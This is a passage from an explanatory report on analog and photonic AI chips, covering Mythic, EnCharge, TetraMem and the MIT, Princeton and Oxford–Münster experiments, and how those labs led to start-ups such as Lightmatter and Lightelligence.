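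An analog circuit can do this roughly in one go. Amplifiers around the grid adjust the voltages on its wires until the currents match the required result, and the voltages are then the answer. With 3-bit cells, the answer is only good to a few bits. The team improves it by repeated correction:

1. The analog circuit solves the equation roughly.
2. A precise multiplication of the matrix by the rough answer shows how far the result misses its target.
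3. The same rough circuit solves the equation again with the miss as the target, which gives a correction.
4. The system adds the correction to the answer and goes back to step 2.

The equation 7x = 3, whose exact solution is 0.428571..., shows why this works. Suppose the rough circuit multiplies the target by 0.13 instead of 1/7, or about 0.143. Every result is then 9% too low.

| Round | Correction | Answer so far | Miss (3 − 7x) | Error |
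| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0.39 | 0.27 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.13 × 0.27 = 0.0351 | 0.4251 | 0.0243 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.13 × 0.0243 = 0.003159 | 0.428259 | 0.002187 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.13 × 0.002187 = 0.000284 | 0.428543 | 0.000197 | 0.007% |

The circuit is still 9% off in every round, but the correction it computes gets smaller each time. Each round adds about 3.5 bits of precision, so it would take seven rounds to reach 24 bits. On real 16 × 16 matrices, the Peking team needed about ten. For a wireless communication task, three rounds were enough to match a 32-bit digital processor.

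Step 2 has to be precise, because an imprecise multiplication would hide the remaining error. The team splits the numbers into 3-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and adds the results with the right place values, as in long multiplication. A 24-bit number takes eight pieces, so this precision requires extra cells and extra conversions. The method also fails when the rough circuit's error exceeds 100%, which can happen with matrices where a tiny change in one entry drastically changes the solution.

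The trick does not help a chip like Mythic's, which multiplies matrices. An equation solver can check its answer by multiplying it by the original matrix, but the only way to check a multiplication is to repeat it more precisely. The solver is more relevant to training, since some training methods solve matrix equations to decide how to change the weights.

The Chinese company Anatrix has since put the Peking work on a single chip, the AX100. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), the chip completed tape-out in October 2026 and solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds in tests. A foundry normally takes months to turn a design into chips, so "completed tape-out" presumably means the finished chips had arrived. In experiments with two AI models, the method reduced the computation needed to update the weights by 92% in one and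 56% in the other. These are Anatrix's own tests, and the large difference suggests the benefit depends heavily on the model.

### Mythic's collapse and return

Dave Fick and Mike Henry founded Mythic in 2012 as Isocline, a University of Michigan spin-out, and renamed it in 2017, according to Caproasia's *United States AI Processing Unit Company Mythic Raised $125 Million*. Its first product was the M1108, whose 108 tiles together deliver up to 35 TOPS, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor*. Each tile combines a grid of flash cells and its converters with a small digital processor, some ordinary memory and a router that passes data to the other tiles.

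Mythic raised $70 million in May 2021 from investors led by BlackRock and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It put its total funding at $165.2 million and said the money would speed up its plans for mass production (Mythic, 2021). In June it launched the M1076, announcing 25 TOPS per chip and a plug-in card for up to 16 chips (Mythic, 2021).

Seventeen months later, Mythic had run out of money. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quotes Ty Garibay, the company's vice president of engineering, who was looking for a new job and wrote that Mythic "ran out of runway with the investors" before it had any revenue. The company survived on a $13 million round in March 2023, and Fick became CEO. The round brought its total funding to $178 million, according to EdgeIR's *Mythic secures $13M for edge AI chip; Lockheed Martin Ventures among investors*. FinSMEs reported at the time that the M1076 was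 already shipping to Lockheed Martin. This is consistent with Garibay's comment only if the deliveries were samples or very small orders, or started after he left.

It is not clear what went wrong. According to Semiconductor Engineering, variation between chips and in their operating conditions was probably a key problem for earlier attempts of this kind. Mythic also had to build a compiler and other software for an unfamiliar machine while its money was running out.

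Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business, became Mythic's CEO in 2024. In December 2025 the company raised $125 million in a round led by DCVC, a venture firm that had backed it since 2016. Honda and Lockheed Martin were among the other investors (Mythic, 2025). With the earlier $178 million, this brings the total to about $303 million. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gives a total of "more than $175 million", which seems to leave out either most of the money raised before the collapse or the new round itself.

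In January 2026 Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital chips. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* notes that Videantis technology runs in 30 million vehicles. Those vehicles use digital processors for rear-view cameras, so they are not evidence that Mythic's analog technology works on the road.

Ozcelik told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, why a digital partner is needed. The analog part only multiplies matrices, which he said covers 95% of the problem, and something has to handle the other 5% without wasting the energy saved. If that 5% also takes 5% of the energy and its energy use doesn't fall, the total saving cannot exceed 20-fold, even if the multiplication uses no energy. To reach the 100-fold advantage over graphics processors that Mythic advertises, the digital part would also have to become at least five times more efficient.

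In late 2026 Mythic's product was the M1, which the company describes as a 25-TOPS chip that uses 3 to 4 watts, or about 6 to 8 TOPS per watt, and holds up to 80 million weights. These specifications match those of the M1076, so the M1 appears to be the 2021 chip under a new name. The 120 TOPS per watt in Mythic's publicity applies to the new architecture, according to Microchip. Mythic says customers in the automotive, robotics and defence industries have the M1, but it has not published sales figures. The two customers or partners it names most often, Honda and Lockheed Martin, are also its investors.

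Under a research agreement, Honda's research subsidiary will develop a chip for cars with Mythic (Honda, 2026). Honda describes its investment as a way to follow Mythic's technology closely and respond flexibly to change, and gives no date for a car that uses the chip. Mythic (2026) expects the first prototypes to be in test vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with production soon after successful trials, so sales to Honda are years away even if everything goes well.

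### EnCharge's route from Princeton

EnCharge grew out of Verma's laboratory at Princeton, which worked out the capacitor method in 2017 and then spent about five years turning it into working chips and software. In Aerospace & Defense Technology's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications*, Verma recounts that the US Defense Department and its research agency DARPA paid for the work, and that the chip manufacturer TSMC gave the group access to its production. The group had already tested the basic technology with public money when it founded the company in 2022. Mythic had to spend investors' money for longer before it had a chip to sell.

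In 2024 the company and Princeton shared a further DARPA award of $18.6 million. In February 2025 Tiger Global led a funding round of more than $100 million, which brought the company's total funding to more than $144 million, according to YesPress.

EnCharge AI announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025. According to the company's specifications, the laptop card delivers more than 200 TOPS on up to 8.25 watts and carries 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The chip is made on a 16-nanometre process. A larger card for workstations has four of the chips and reaches about 1,000 TOPS at 40 watts.

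These figures cover the whole card, which makes them more informative than most in this field. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, compares the card's 24 TOPS per watt with the 150 that Verma quotes for matrix multiplication alone. If both numbers refer to the same kind of arithmetic, the analog grids use about 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts, and the other 84% goes to memory, control and moving data. Making the grids twice as efficient would then save less than a tenth of the card's power.

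Eighteen months after the announcement, EnCharge had not published a price, a date for general sale, a customer's name or a benchmark. It had filled one early-access programme and opened another. Peddie treats the EN100 as not yet in volume production, which seems right. EnCharge is aiming at industrial automation, retail, logistics and above all defence, where machines often run on batteries and cannot rely on a network connection.

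### TetraMem, Rain AI and the smallest chips

TetraMem has had working chips for some time but is at an earlier commercial stage. Its 22-nanometre MLX200 has passed validation, meaning the manufactured chip works as designed. In October 2026 the company announced the tape-out of the 12-nanometre MLX300, which has room for up to 64 million 4-bit weights. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, gives the MLX300's target efficiency as more than 50 to 80 TOPS per watt. Nobody could have measured this yet because the foundry had only just received the design.

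The memory manufacturer SK hynix has also worked with TetraMem and the University of Southern California on an experimental chip. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, found the chip's energy use promising but thought the team had failed to show its full potential. Interest from such a large company still matters, because resistive memory needs manufacturing steps that an ordinary logic factory does not offer by default.

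Other resistive-memory companies are selling to researchers. In November 2026, Weebit Nano showed a board for in-memory computing experiments, with sample code (Turudic, 2026, *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*).

Rain AI, a San Francisco start-up, began in 2017 with a brain-inspired analog design based on memristors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of Rain's chips. Rain later abandoned analog for digital computing in memory, in which small logic circuits sit among the memory cells and do exact arithmetic. In 2025 the company failed to raise a planned $150 million and began looking for a buyer.

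Some companies make analog chips for devices that listen or watch all day on a small battery. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* describes one, the GPX-10, which uses at most 120 milliwatts, and only 80 microwatts while waiting for a voice command. At 80 microwatts it performs an estimated 0.3 billion operations a second, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Mythic's M1 can. TechInsights doubts the maker's claim of up to 32-bit precision because analog circuits are inaccurate.

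Aspinity's AML100 has a similar job. It analyses the signal from a sensor and wakes a bigger processor when something relevant happens. Moyer reports in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* that the company, founded in 2015, had raised only $19 million. A device like this avoids some of the usual problems because sensor signals are already analog, the network is tiny, and a false alarm only wakes the main processor briefly.

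### Why these chips went into small devices first

Capacity is the main reason, because a chip that keeps its weights in its memory cells can only run a network that fits in them. The M1076 holds 79.69 million weights, so a language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, would need 88 chips (7,000 / 79.69 = 87.8). Those chips would need six of Mythic's 16-chip cards and use roughly 260 to 350 watts. At 8 bits per weight, the same model takes up 7 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

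| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips for 7 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythic M1076 (2021) | 79.69 million | 88 |
| TetraMem MLX300 (taped out 2026) | 64 million | 110 |
| IBM speech chip (2023) | about 9 million, as used | 778 |

Image recognition suits these chips much better. ResNet-50, one of the networks Mythic advertised for its first chip, has about 25 million weights, so an M1076 could hold three copies of it. Such a network also makes frequent use of the cells, because it applies the same weights at thousands of positions in every picture.

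At 25 TOPS, the M1076 can use each weight about 157,000 times a second. This is slightly less than ETANN managed in 1989, although the newer chip has almost 8,000 times as many weights. If 88 M1076 chips ran a language model for a single user at 20 tokens a second, they would use each weight only 20 times a second and be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Idle cells use little energy, but the owner still has to pay for the silicon. Verma's objection to storing whole models in analog cells is about this waste.

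Flash also rules out running a large model through a small chip piece by piece. A single M1076 would have to rewrite its cells 88 times for every token. Microchip quotes 100,000 rewrites for its cells, so the chip would wear out after about 1,100 tokens, or less than two pages of text. Serving many users at once would yield more tokens before the chip wore out, but not enough to make this practical. Writing to flash is also so slow that generating even two pages would take a very long time.

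### How the companies propose to run larger models

Mythic plans to use more chips. Its next product, Vanguard, is due in 2027 and pairs an analog chip from GlobalFoundries with a digital one from TSMC. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* specifies 30 million cells and 4,096 converters for each analog chip. That is fewer than half as many cells as the M1 has, and a 7-billion-weight model would need at least 234 of the new analog chips.

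Mythic plans to connect its chips in large numbers. Its *How it works* describes a single chiplet (a small chip) that runs at 0.7 watts in a camera or drone, and a language-model engine made from 1,024 or more chiplets. If each chiplet contains one Vanguard analog chip and every weight fits in one cell, 1,024 of them would hold about 31 billion weights and use about 720 watts, which is plausible for a mid-sized language model. Mythic says that it can also serve models with a trillion weights, but that would take more than 33,000 chiplets, and the benchmarks it quotes for these models are internal.

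Holding all the weights would solve only part of the problem. Sharad Chole, Expedera's chief scientist, told Semiconductor Engineering that the weights dominate the traffic when a model works with about 256 tokens of text, but that intermediate results become an important part of it at 32,000 tokens. He argued that if moving those results takes most of the power, keeping the weights in analog cells cannot make up for it. Flash is poorly suited to storing the results because they change with every token, so Mythic's digital chip would have to handle them.

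EnCharge's chips keep reloading their cells with weights from ordinary memory, a design that Gopalakrishnan's slides describe as "not weight stationary". The EN100's 32 gigabytes of memory easily hold a 7-billion-weight model, but its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read the weights. Peddie calculates that at 68 gigabytes a second, one chip could generate at most about 10 tokens a second with 8-bit weights. The four-chip card could generate about 8 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights.

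The analog grids contribute almost nothing to this speed. For each token, reading 7 gigabytes takes about 100 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds at 200 TOPS. A digital chip with the same memory and a hundredth of the computing power would generate text just as fast. The EN100's computing power is more useful for reading a long prompt, because the chip then reuses each weight many times. With a prompt of about 1,500 tokens, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the memory. The chip should also do well on image recognition, which reuses weights too.

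Gopalakrishnan acknowledges the memory problem. He suggests stacking memory on the processor, and he expects some language models to switch from writing one token at a time to diffusion, which refines many tokens together. Diffusion models do much more arithmetic for every weight they load, which would suit EnCharge's chip far better. Neo Semiconductor has proposed doing the multiplication inside stacked main memory, which has room for very large models. The idea was still a concept when Semiconductor Engineering described it, and the heat from so many cells conducting at once was an obvious worry.

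Sagence says customers can store several models on one of its chips. TetraMem is aiming the MLX300 at audio, vision and small language models, for which 64 million weights can be enough.

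## University labs found the photonic start-ups, 2016 to 2021

Mythic and EnCharge multiply with electrical circuits. In the same years, university groups developed several ways to multiply with light on a chip. The layouts from MIT, Princeton, and a collaboration of Oxford, Münster and EPFL in Lausanne each led to at least one company. The first experiments were small, with no matrix larger than 9 × 4.

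### The MIT vowel experiment

Nicholas Harris, a doctoral student in Dirk Englund's laboratory at MIT, had designed a silicon chip for quantum computing research. It contained 56 Mach-Zehnder interferometers, devices that split light, delay part of it and recombine it. In *Deep learning with coherent nanophotonic circuits*, published in June 2017, Shen, Harris and colleagues used this chip to run a small neural network that distinguished four spoken vowels.

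The data consisted of 360 vowel samples from 90 speakers. Four numbers described how each sample's power was spread over different frequencies. The team trained the network on an ordinary computer with half of the samples and kept the other half for testing. The network had two layers of four units, so it needed only two multiplications by a 4 × 4 matrix, or 32 MACs, per vowel.

Even this was too much for the chip to do in one go, so the light went through it four times with different settings:

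1. The sample's four numbers set the strength of four light beams.
2. Two passes through the chip performed the first matrix multiplication.
3. Detectors measured the light, and a computer calculated the nonlinear step. It used the formula for a material that becomes more transparent in bright light.
4. Two more passes performed the second multiplication, and the detectors read the answer.

The optical network identified 138 of the 180 test samples correctly (76.7%), and the same network on a digital computer identified 165 (91.7%). On the two easier vowels, the chip scored 84 out of 90 and the computer scored 90. On the two vowels that overlap heavily in the data, the chip scored 54 out of 90 and the computer scored 75. The 76.7% came from the best calibrated of three complete test runs, and the other two runs both exceeded 70%.

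Shen and colleagues blamed most of the gap on heat. Tiny heaters set the delays in the interferometers, and each heater also warmed its neighbours. In tests of single interferometers, the settings were accurate enough for about 90% correct answers, according to the team's simulation. The team proposed further calibration and trenches between the components as remedies.

*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional neural hardware, calls the experiment one of the first convincing demonstrations that interfering light can perform trainable matrix operations. That seems fair, but the team did not measure any gain in speed or energy efficiency. *Ultrafast single-channel machine vision based on neuro-inspired photonic computing* (2023) reports that a later photonic system scored 88.3% on a similar four-vowel test, but that system used ten numbers per vowel instead of four, so the scores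 are hard to compare.

The energy claims were for a future chip that would read its results 100 billion times a second, hold its settings without power and do the nonlinear steps in light. On these assumptions, a network with m layers of N units would use 5/(mN) femtojoules per operation. For an image-recognition network with mN of about 100,000, this is 20 million times less than the 1 picojoule the team assumed for an ideal digital machine. Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016) wrote "tens of millions times more efficient" in their preprint, but only "far more efficient" in the published version.

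The formula leaves out the energy used by the converters. For a single layer of 1,000 units, it gives 0.01 femtojoules per MAC, but converters that use 1 picojoule each would add about 200 times as much.

### How an interferometer mesh holds a matrix

An interferometer of this kind has two inputs and two outputs. One splitter mixes the two beams equally, a heater delays the light in one arm, and a second splitter mixes the beams again. The delay determines how much light leaves through each output. Another heater adjusts the phase of one beam, meaning the position of its peaks and troughs.

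A mesh represents numbers as the amplitudes, or heights, of light waves, and a wave shifted by half a wavelength represents a negative number. With suitable settings, the interferometer rotates a pair of numbers as if they were coordinates on a map. If the angle has a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, inputs of 3 and 4 become 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so 9 + 16 = 25 units of power go in and 0 + 25 come out. A rotation only redistributes the light, so in principle it takes no energy.

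Most matrices are not rotations, but every matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a separate scaling of each channel and another rotation. Mathematicians call this factoring singular value decomposition. The matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.75) and (0.9, 0.1), which turned (2, 4) into (4, 2.2) in the resistor grid, works out like this:

| Step | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 2 | 4 |
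| Rotate by 31° | 3.78 | 2.39 |
| Scale by 1.16 and 0.54 | 4.38 | 1.29 |
| Flip the sign of channel 2 and rotate by 45° | 4.00 | 2.20 |

A chip without amplifiers cannot scale a signal by more than 1, so it would scale by 1 and 0.47, and the electronics would multiply the result by 1.16. An ordinary photodetector measures only power, so telling a negative result from a positive one requires an extra reference beam.

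For more than two channels, a mesh of interferometers builds a large rotation from many 2 × 2 rotations. A program calculates the settings one interferometer at a time, choosing each angle and phase to make one more off-diagonal entry of the matrix zero. An N × N rotation takes N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, so two rotations and N scaling elements use N² elements in total, the same as the number of weights. No interferometer corresponds to a single weight, so changing one weight generally means changing settings throughout the mesh.

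The light also has to pass through many interferometers in a row, up to 2N − 3 for one rotation in the triangular mesh that MIT used. In *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers*, Clements, Humphreys and colleagues (2016) found a rectangular arrangement with the same number of interferometers but a longest path of only N. Its paths are also more nearly equal in length, so losses mostly dim the whole output instead of distorting it.

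The table below assumes the rectangular layout and a loss of 0.2 decibels (4.5%) per interferometer, a figure Clements and colleagues took from an existing six-channel chip. The last two columns cover splitters that do not divide the light exactly in half, using formulas from *Stability of Self-Configuring Large Multiport Interferometers* (Hamerly, Bandyopadhyay and Englund, 2021).

| Channels (N) | Interferometers | Longest path | Light left | Error per rotation | Error after correction |
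| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 66% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 129 | 0.3% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,001 | practically none | 89% | 33% |

If σ is the typical error of a splitter, expressed as an angle in radians, the error of one rotation is σ√(2(N − 1)). It grows with the square root of N because independent errors partly cancel. Random errors in the phase settings build up similarly. The table uses σ = 0.02, which Hamerly and colleagues consider reasonable. Adjusting the phases to compensate for the splitter errors reduces the error to about 0.8Nσ². Some error remains because an interferometer with uneven splitters cannot send all its light to one output, and large rotations need many interferometers to come close to doing so. With σ = 0.02, a 32 × 32 mesh can reproduce only about 1% of all rotations exactly.

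Shen and colleagues were far more optimistic about loss. They estimated that a network with 1,000 neurons would lose about half its light. They counted only scattering in the light channels, at 0.003 decibels per interferometer, and assumed a path of 1,000 interferometers. Two rotations in a row would double that path and leave about a quarter of the light. Better manufacturing can reduce the losses, but larger meshes will still be dimmer and less accurate than smaller ones. This conflicts with the need for large matrices, which make better use of the converters.

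### Princeton's microring weight banks

Paul Prucnal's group at Princeton avoided the long chains by giving each input its own wavelength. *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks* (Tait, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes the layout. All the wavelengths share one light channel, and splitters send a copy of the light to each output, where it passes a weight bank, a row of microrings with one for each wavelength.

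A ring tuned exactly to its wavelength diverts all of that light into a second channel, while one tuned well away from it lets the light pass, and settings in between split it. Each channel ends at a photodetector, and the circuit subtracts the current produced by the diverted light from the current produced by the light that passed. A ring that passes 75% of its light and diverts 25% therefore applies a weight of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and a ring that diverts everything applies a weight of −1. The detectors respond to the total power at all wavelengths, so they add up the weighted inputs. The result can then drive a modulator, whose curved response supplies the nonlinear step, and go out on a new wavelength to the next neurons.

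An N × N matrix again takes N² elements, but each ring holds one weight and acts mainly on one wavelength. The number of inputs depends on how many wavelengths a bank can keep apart, which the Princeton group calculated at about 108. Tait and colleagues put the area of the rings at 625 square micrometres per weight, compared with 20,000 for the MIT mesh.

Their experiment used six weights to connect two neurons and one outside input. The rings were on the chip, but the modulators and detectors were not. The neurons fed their outputs back to each other. As the team increased this feedback, the circuit switched from a steady state to oscillation, much as the equations for such a network predict. It oscillated at only 1,000 to 5,000 cycles a second because the team had filtered out faster signals to keep the behaviour simple. *Multi-channel control for microring weight banks* reports a separate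 experiment in which Tait, Ferreira De Lima and colleagues added together four weighted inputs at 2 GHz. The group also reported a 294-fold speed-up over an ordinary processor on a set of equations, but that figure came from a simulation of 24 neurons.

The weak point is the power needed for tuning. Small differences in manufacturing shift a ring's wavelength, and Tait and colleagues estimated that correcting this with a heater would take 5.2 milliwatts per ring on average. The 576 rings of the simulated network would need 3 watts, while its lasers would need about 0.1 watts. At the simulated rate of 1 billion signals a second, the heaters alone would use 5.2 pJ per MAC, at least five times as much as a digital accelerator. Tait and colleagues mention an electrical tuning method that uses almost no steady power, but their experiment used heaters.

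In 2016 the rings were accurate to 4.1 bits plus a sign. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) reached 9 bits with two rings in *Silicon microring synapses enable photonic deep learning beyond 9-bit precision*. They added a faint test signal to each input, measured its strength at the output and adjusted the heaters until the weight was correct. The method detects drift anywhere between the modulator and the detector, whereas earlier ones monitored only the ring. It also reduced the effect of retuning one weight on its neighbour, from an 8.8% change to 1.5%.

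Setting one ring this way took 13 seconds, and setting two took 16. The time hardly grows with the number of rings, but it would have to be much shorter for a chip to load a large model's weights block by block. The 2021 version of the method suited a small network with fixed weights.

### The phase-change crossbar

The European group built an optical version of the resistor grid. In *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core*, Feldmann, Youngblood and colleagues (2020) laid out light channels in rows and columns, with a patch of phase-change material 3 micrometres across at each crossing. As in IBM's electronic chips, a mixture of crystal and glass stores a weight, but here the crystal absorbs most of the light and the glass lets most of it through. Light pulses write the weight, which remains stored without power.

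Each input enters a row on its own wavelength. Splitters divide the light equally among the columns, the patches absorb part of it, and a detector at the end of each column adds up the rest. For negative weights, the team treated a half-absorbing patch as zero and subtracted a reference value, either in software or with an extra column on the chip.

The same grid can also process several vectors at once if each has its own set of wavelengths. Four vectors of four numbers take 16 wavelengths, which the team generated with a frequency comb, a microscopic ring that turns a single laser into many evenly spaced wavelengths. An electronic grid would need four copies of the matrix to process four vectors at once.

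Loss of light again limits the size of the matrix. Splitting an input among n columns gives each column 1/n of the light, and merging m rows into one column keeps only 1/m of that. At most 1/36 of an input's light therefore reaches any one detector in a 9 × 4 matrix, and at most 1/4,096 in a 64 × 64 matrix, before losses at the splitters and crossings. The group made grids of up to 32 × 32 to measure the loss, but calculated only with smaller ones.

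In the main test, the chip performed the first layer of a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The network classified 95.3% of them correctly, against 96.1% for the calculated result. The first layer takes 11,664 MACs per image, and the second, which the photonic matrix did not compute, takes 29,160. The inputs arrived at 2 GHz in this test. An earlier demonstration, which highlighted the edges in a single picture, took about four minutes because the components that set the inputs were slow.

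Feldmann and colleagues measured a precision of 5 bits and calculated an efficiency of 0.4 TOPS per watt, counting the power for the light, modulators and converters. This equals 5 pJ per MAC, again well above the digital range. They based their headline speed of 2 trillion MACs a second on a 9 × 4 matrix, four vectors at once and 14 GHz, which they had demonstrated separately but not all together.

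| | Interferometer mesh | Microring bank | Phase-change crossbar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets a weight | Many interferometers together | One ring | One patch |
| Power to hold it | About 10 mW per heater | About 5 mW per ring | None |
| Size in the experiment | 4 × 4 | 2 × 3 | 9 × 4 |
| Accuracy | About 2% error per output | 4.1 bits plus sign | 5 bits |
| What limits size | Loss and errors along the path | Number of wavelengths | Splitting and merging of light |

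### One MIT team becomes two companies

Harris had planned to become a professor. He told MIT News, in *Startup accelerates progress toward light-speed computing*, that he became interested in deep learning when he saw students leaving overcrowded lectures on it, and realized that his quantum chips could do the arithmetic it uses. He decided that a start-up would attract more funding and let him work faster. Yichen Shen, the paper's other lead author, came from the laboratory of the physicist Marin Soljačić. Shen had not thought of starting a company until he posted the preprint in 2016 and an investor at the venture firm Founders Fund e-mailed him, according to Xconomy's *Out of MIT, a $21M Startup Battle Brews Over Next-Gen A.I. Chips*.

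At first they worked together on a team called Lightmatter, which in May 2017 won $75,000 at Harvard and then the $100,000 grand prize in MIT's start-up competition. Shen was still speaking for the team in MIT Sloan's *Computing faster with light, not electricity, Lightmatter wins MIT $100K Launch*. MIT News' *MIT $100K winner's optical chips perform AI computations at light speed* describes the invention as "fully optical chips" and mentions a prototype for simple speech recognition, but the prototype in the paper left the nonlinear step to a computer. Soljačić was more careful when the paper came out a month later, saying in MIT News' *New system allows optical "deep learning"* that the team had shown the crucial building blocks but not the full system, and that earlier promoters of optical computing had promised far too much.

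By early 2018, Harris and Shen had founded separate companies. Harris founded Lightmatter in September 2017 with Darius Bunandar, also from Englund's laboratory, and the business graduate Thomas Graham (Feldman 2018, *Photonic computing company takes aim at artificial intelligence*). Shen founded Lightelligence with Soljačić and others. Xconomy's anonymous sources blamed the split on differences in personality, culture and strategy, but neither founder had explained it publicly. Lightelligence announced that it would have an exclusive licence from MIT. Global Venturing's *Big deal Lightmatter and Lightelligence signal rivalry* took this to mean that the two companies were using different patents.

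In February 2018, Lightmatter raised $11 million from Matrix Partners and Spark Capital, and Lightelligence raised about $10 million. Baidu Ventures, part of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was reportedly a lead investor in Lightelligence. Shen had met investors on a trip to China arranged through a Tsinghua alumni programme. The published evidence behind both rounds was the vowel experiment, which used 32 MACs per sample and was less accurate than a digital computer. Investors were paying for the team and the estimates of what a larger chip could do. Shen admitted that his first thought had been "This will replace Intel!", and that he had since learned how far a university result is from a product.

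### Where the other companies came from

| Company | Founded | Origin | Layout or technology at the start | Founders include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightmatter | 2017 | MIT (Englund) | Interferometer mesh | Nicholas Harris, Darius Bunandar, Thomas Graham |
| Lightelligence | 2017 | MIT (Soljačić) | Interferometer mesh | Yichen Shen, Huaiyu Meng, Spencer Powers, Marin Soljačić |
| Luminous Computing | 2018 | Princeton (Prucnal) | Microring weight banks | Mitchell Nahmias, Marcus Gomez, Michael Gao |
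| Q.ANT | 2018 | Trumpf, a German laser maker | Light circuits in lithium niobate | Michael Förtsch |
| Neurophos | 2020 | Duke (David Smith) | Metamaterial modulators | Patrick Bowen, Andrew Traverso |
| Salience Labs | 2021 | Oxford and Münster | Phase-change crossbar | Johannes Feldmann, Vaysh Kewada |
| Lumai | About 2021 | Oxford (Alexander Lvovsky) | Beams and lenses in open space | Xianxin Guo, James Spall |

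Luminous and Salience Labs have the clearest links to the Princeton and European experiments. Nahmias of Luminous co-wrote both of Tait's papers, and Feldmann of Salience Labs is the first author of the crossbar paper. When Luminous first raised money, in 2019, the Princeton group had published weighted sums of four inputs and the two-neuron network. When Salience Labs first raised money, in 2022, the European experiments had already processed 10,000 images on a chip, though only one small layer of the network ran optically.

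The other three started from different technology. Lumai's founders worked with free beams of light on a laboratory bench, an approach closer to Lenslet's than to that of a photonic chip. Neurophos came from a laboratory known for metamaterials, artificial structures that control light in ways natural materials cannot, and set out to make modulators far smaller than usual. Trumpf, rather than a university, set up and financed Q.ANT, so the company did not have to win over outside investors with an early prototype. Q.ANT uses lithium niobate, which changes light's phase in response to a voltage, without a heater.

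### Comet and the first PACE

Lightelligence showed its first complete prototype, Comet, in 2019, a year after its first funding round. Comet had about 100 photonic and electronic devices and recognized handwritten digits. It ran at 100 kilohertz, too slow to compete with a digital chip. Lightelligence says the test used a model written in TensorFlow, Google's standard software for neural networks. Comet improved on the vowel experiment mainly because a user could run ordinary software on it.

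The first PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) followed in December 2021. It could hold a 64 × 64 matrix and ran at 1 GHz, with a photonic chip and an electronic chip stacked in one package. It had more than 12,000 devices, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lightelligence Puts New Chip Through Its Paces*. Meng, the chief technology officer, said PACE had nearly a million times Comet's computing power. He multiplied the increase in devices (120-fold) by the increase in clock speed (10,000-fold), so this is not a measured speed-up. If PACE completed one matrix-vector multiplication per cycle, its peak rate was about 4 trillion MACs a second, or 8 TOPS.

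Lightelligence demonstrated PACE on Ising problems rather than on a neural network. In an Ising problem, each of many linked variables must be +1 or −1, and the goal is to find the combination that minimizes an energy function. The algorithm, which Shen had helped to develop at MIT, repeatedly multiplies the current values by a fixed matrix, applies a simple nonlinear step and feeds the result back in. This task suits the chip unusually well. The weights never need reloading, and because each step must wait for the one before, a GPU cannot speed up a run by doing many steps at once.

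The company reported that PACE ran this algorithm hundreds of times faster than Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming GPU. It was only about 25 times faster than competing algorithms for the same problems, which is the more relevant comparison for customers because they would use the best method available. Either figure is a poor guide to PACE's speed on neural networks with millions of weights, which it would have to load a block at a time. Detailed measurements of PACE did not appear in Nature until 2025.

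By the end of 2021 Lightelligence had more than 150 employees and had raised over $100 million. Its president, Powers, told Optics and Photonics News that the company would release a limited run of a pilot accelerator card for general AI work to selected partners in 2022, and a product for a broader market in 2023.

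## Photonic companies turn from computing to data links, 2020 to 2026

Lightelligence expected to sell photonic accelerator cards by 2023. Lightmatter, a rival that grew out of the same MIT experiment, had similar plans for a processor called Envise. By October 2024, Lightmatter was raising $400 million for a different product, Passage, which carries data between other companies' chips. Salience Labs moved into optical switches, and other companies that began with optical computing switched to software or encryption.

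### Lightmatter from Envise to Passage

Lightmatter designed its Envise chip to multiply matrices with light and leave the rest to digital electronics. *Building What Comes Next*, a history and roadmap on the company's website, dates the chip's debut to the 2020 Hot Chips conference, a yearly meeting of processor designers. Yung's company profile, *Lightmatter*, gives 2021. According to Yung, a server with 16 Envise chips used 3 kilowatts, while an equivalent Nvidia A100 system used 6.5. That is 54% less power, but the comparison is with a GPU from 2020, whose successor Nvidia released in 2022.

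Customers could keep writing their networks in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, but Lightmatter had to supply all the software between PyTorch and the Envise chip. Its compiler divided large networks among several chips, lowered the precision of the numbers where it could and worked out the order of operations. Lightmatter also wrote a debugger, a profiler for finding slow steps, and a kit for compressing networks and retraining them at low precision.

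Passage followed in 2021. In its original form, it is a base layer of silicon with light channels that carry data between up to 48 processor or memory chips mounted on top. Lightmatter was already interested in connections. Each Envise chip had its own optical link, at 6.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second, and Yung says that in 2020 the company was already offering Amazon and Google a way to get rid of the tangle of cables between their servers.

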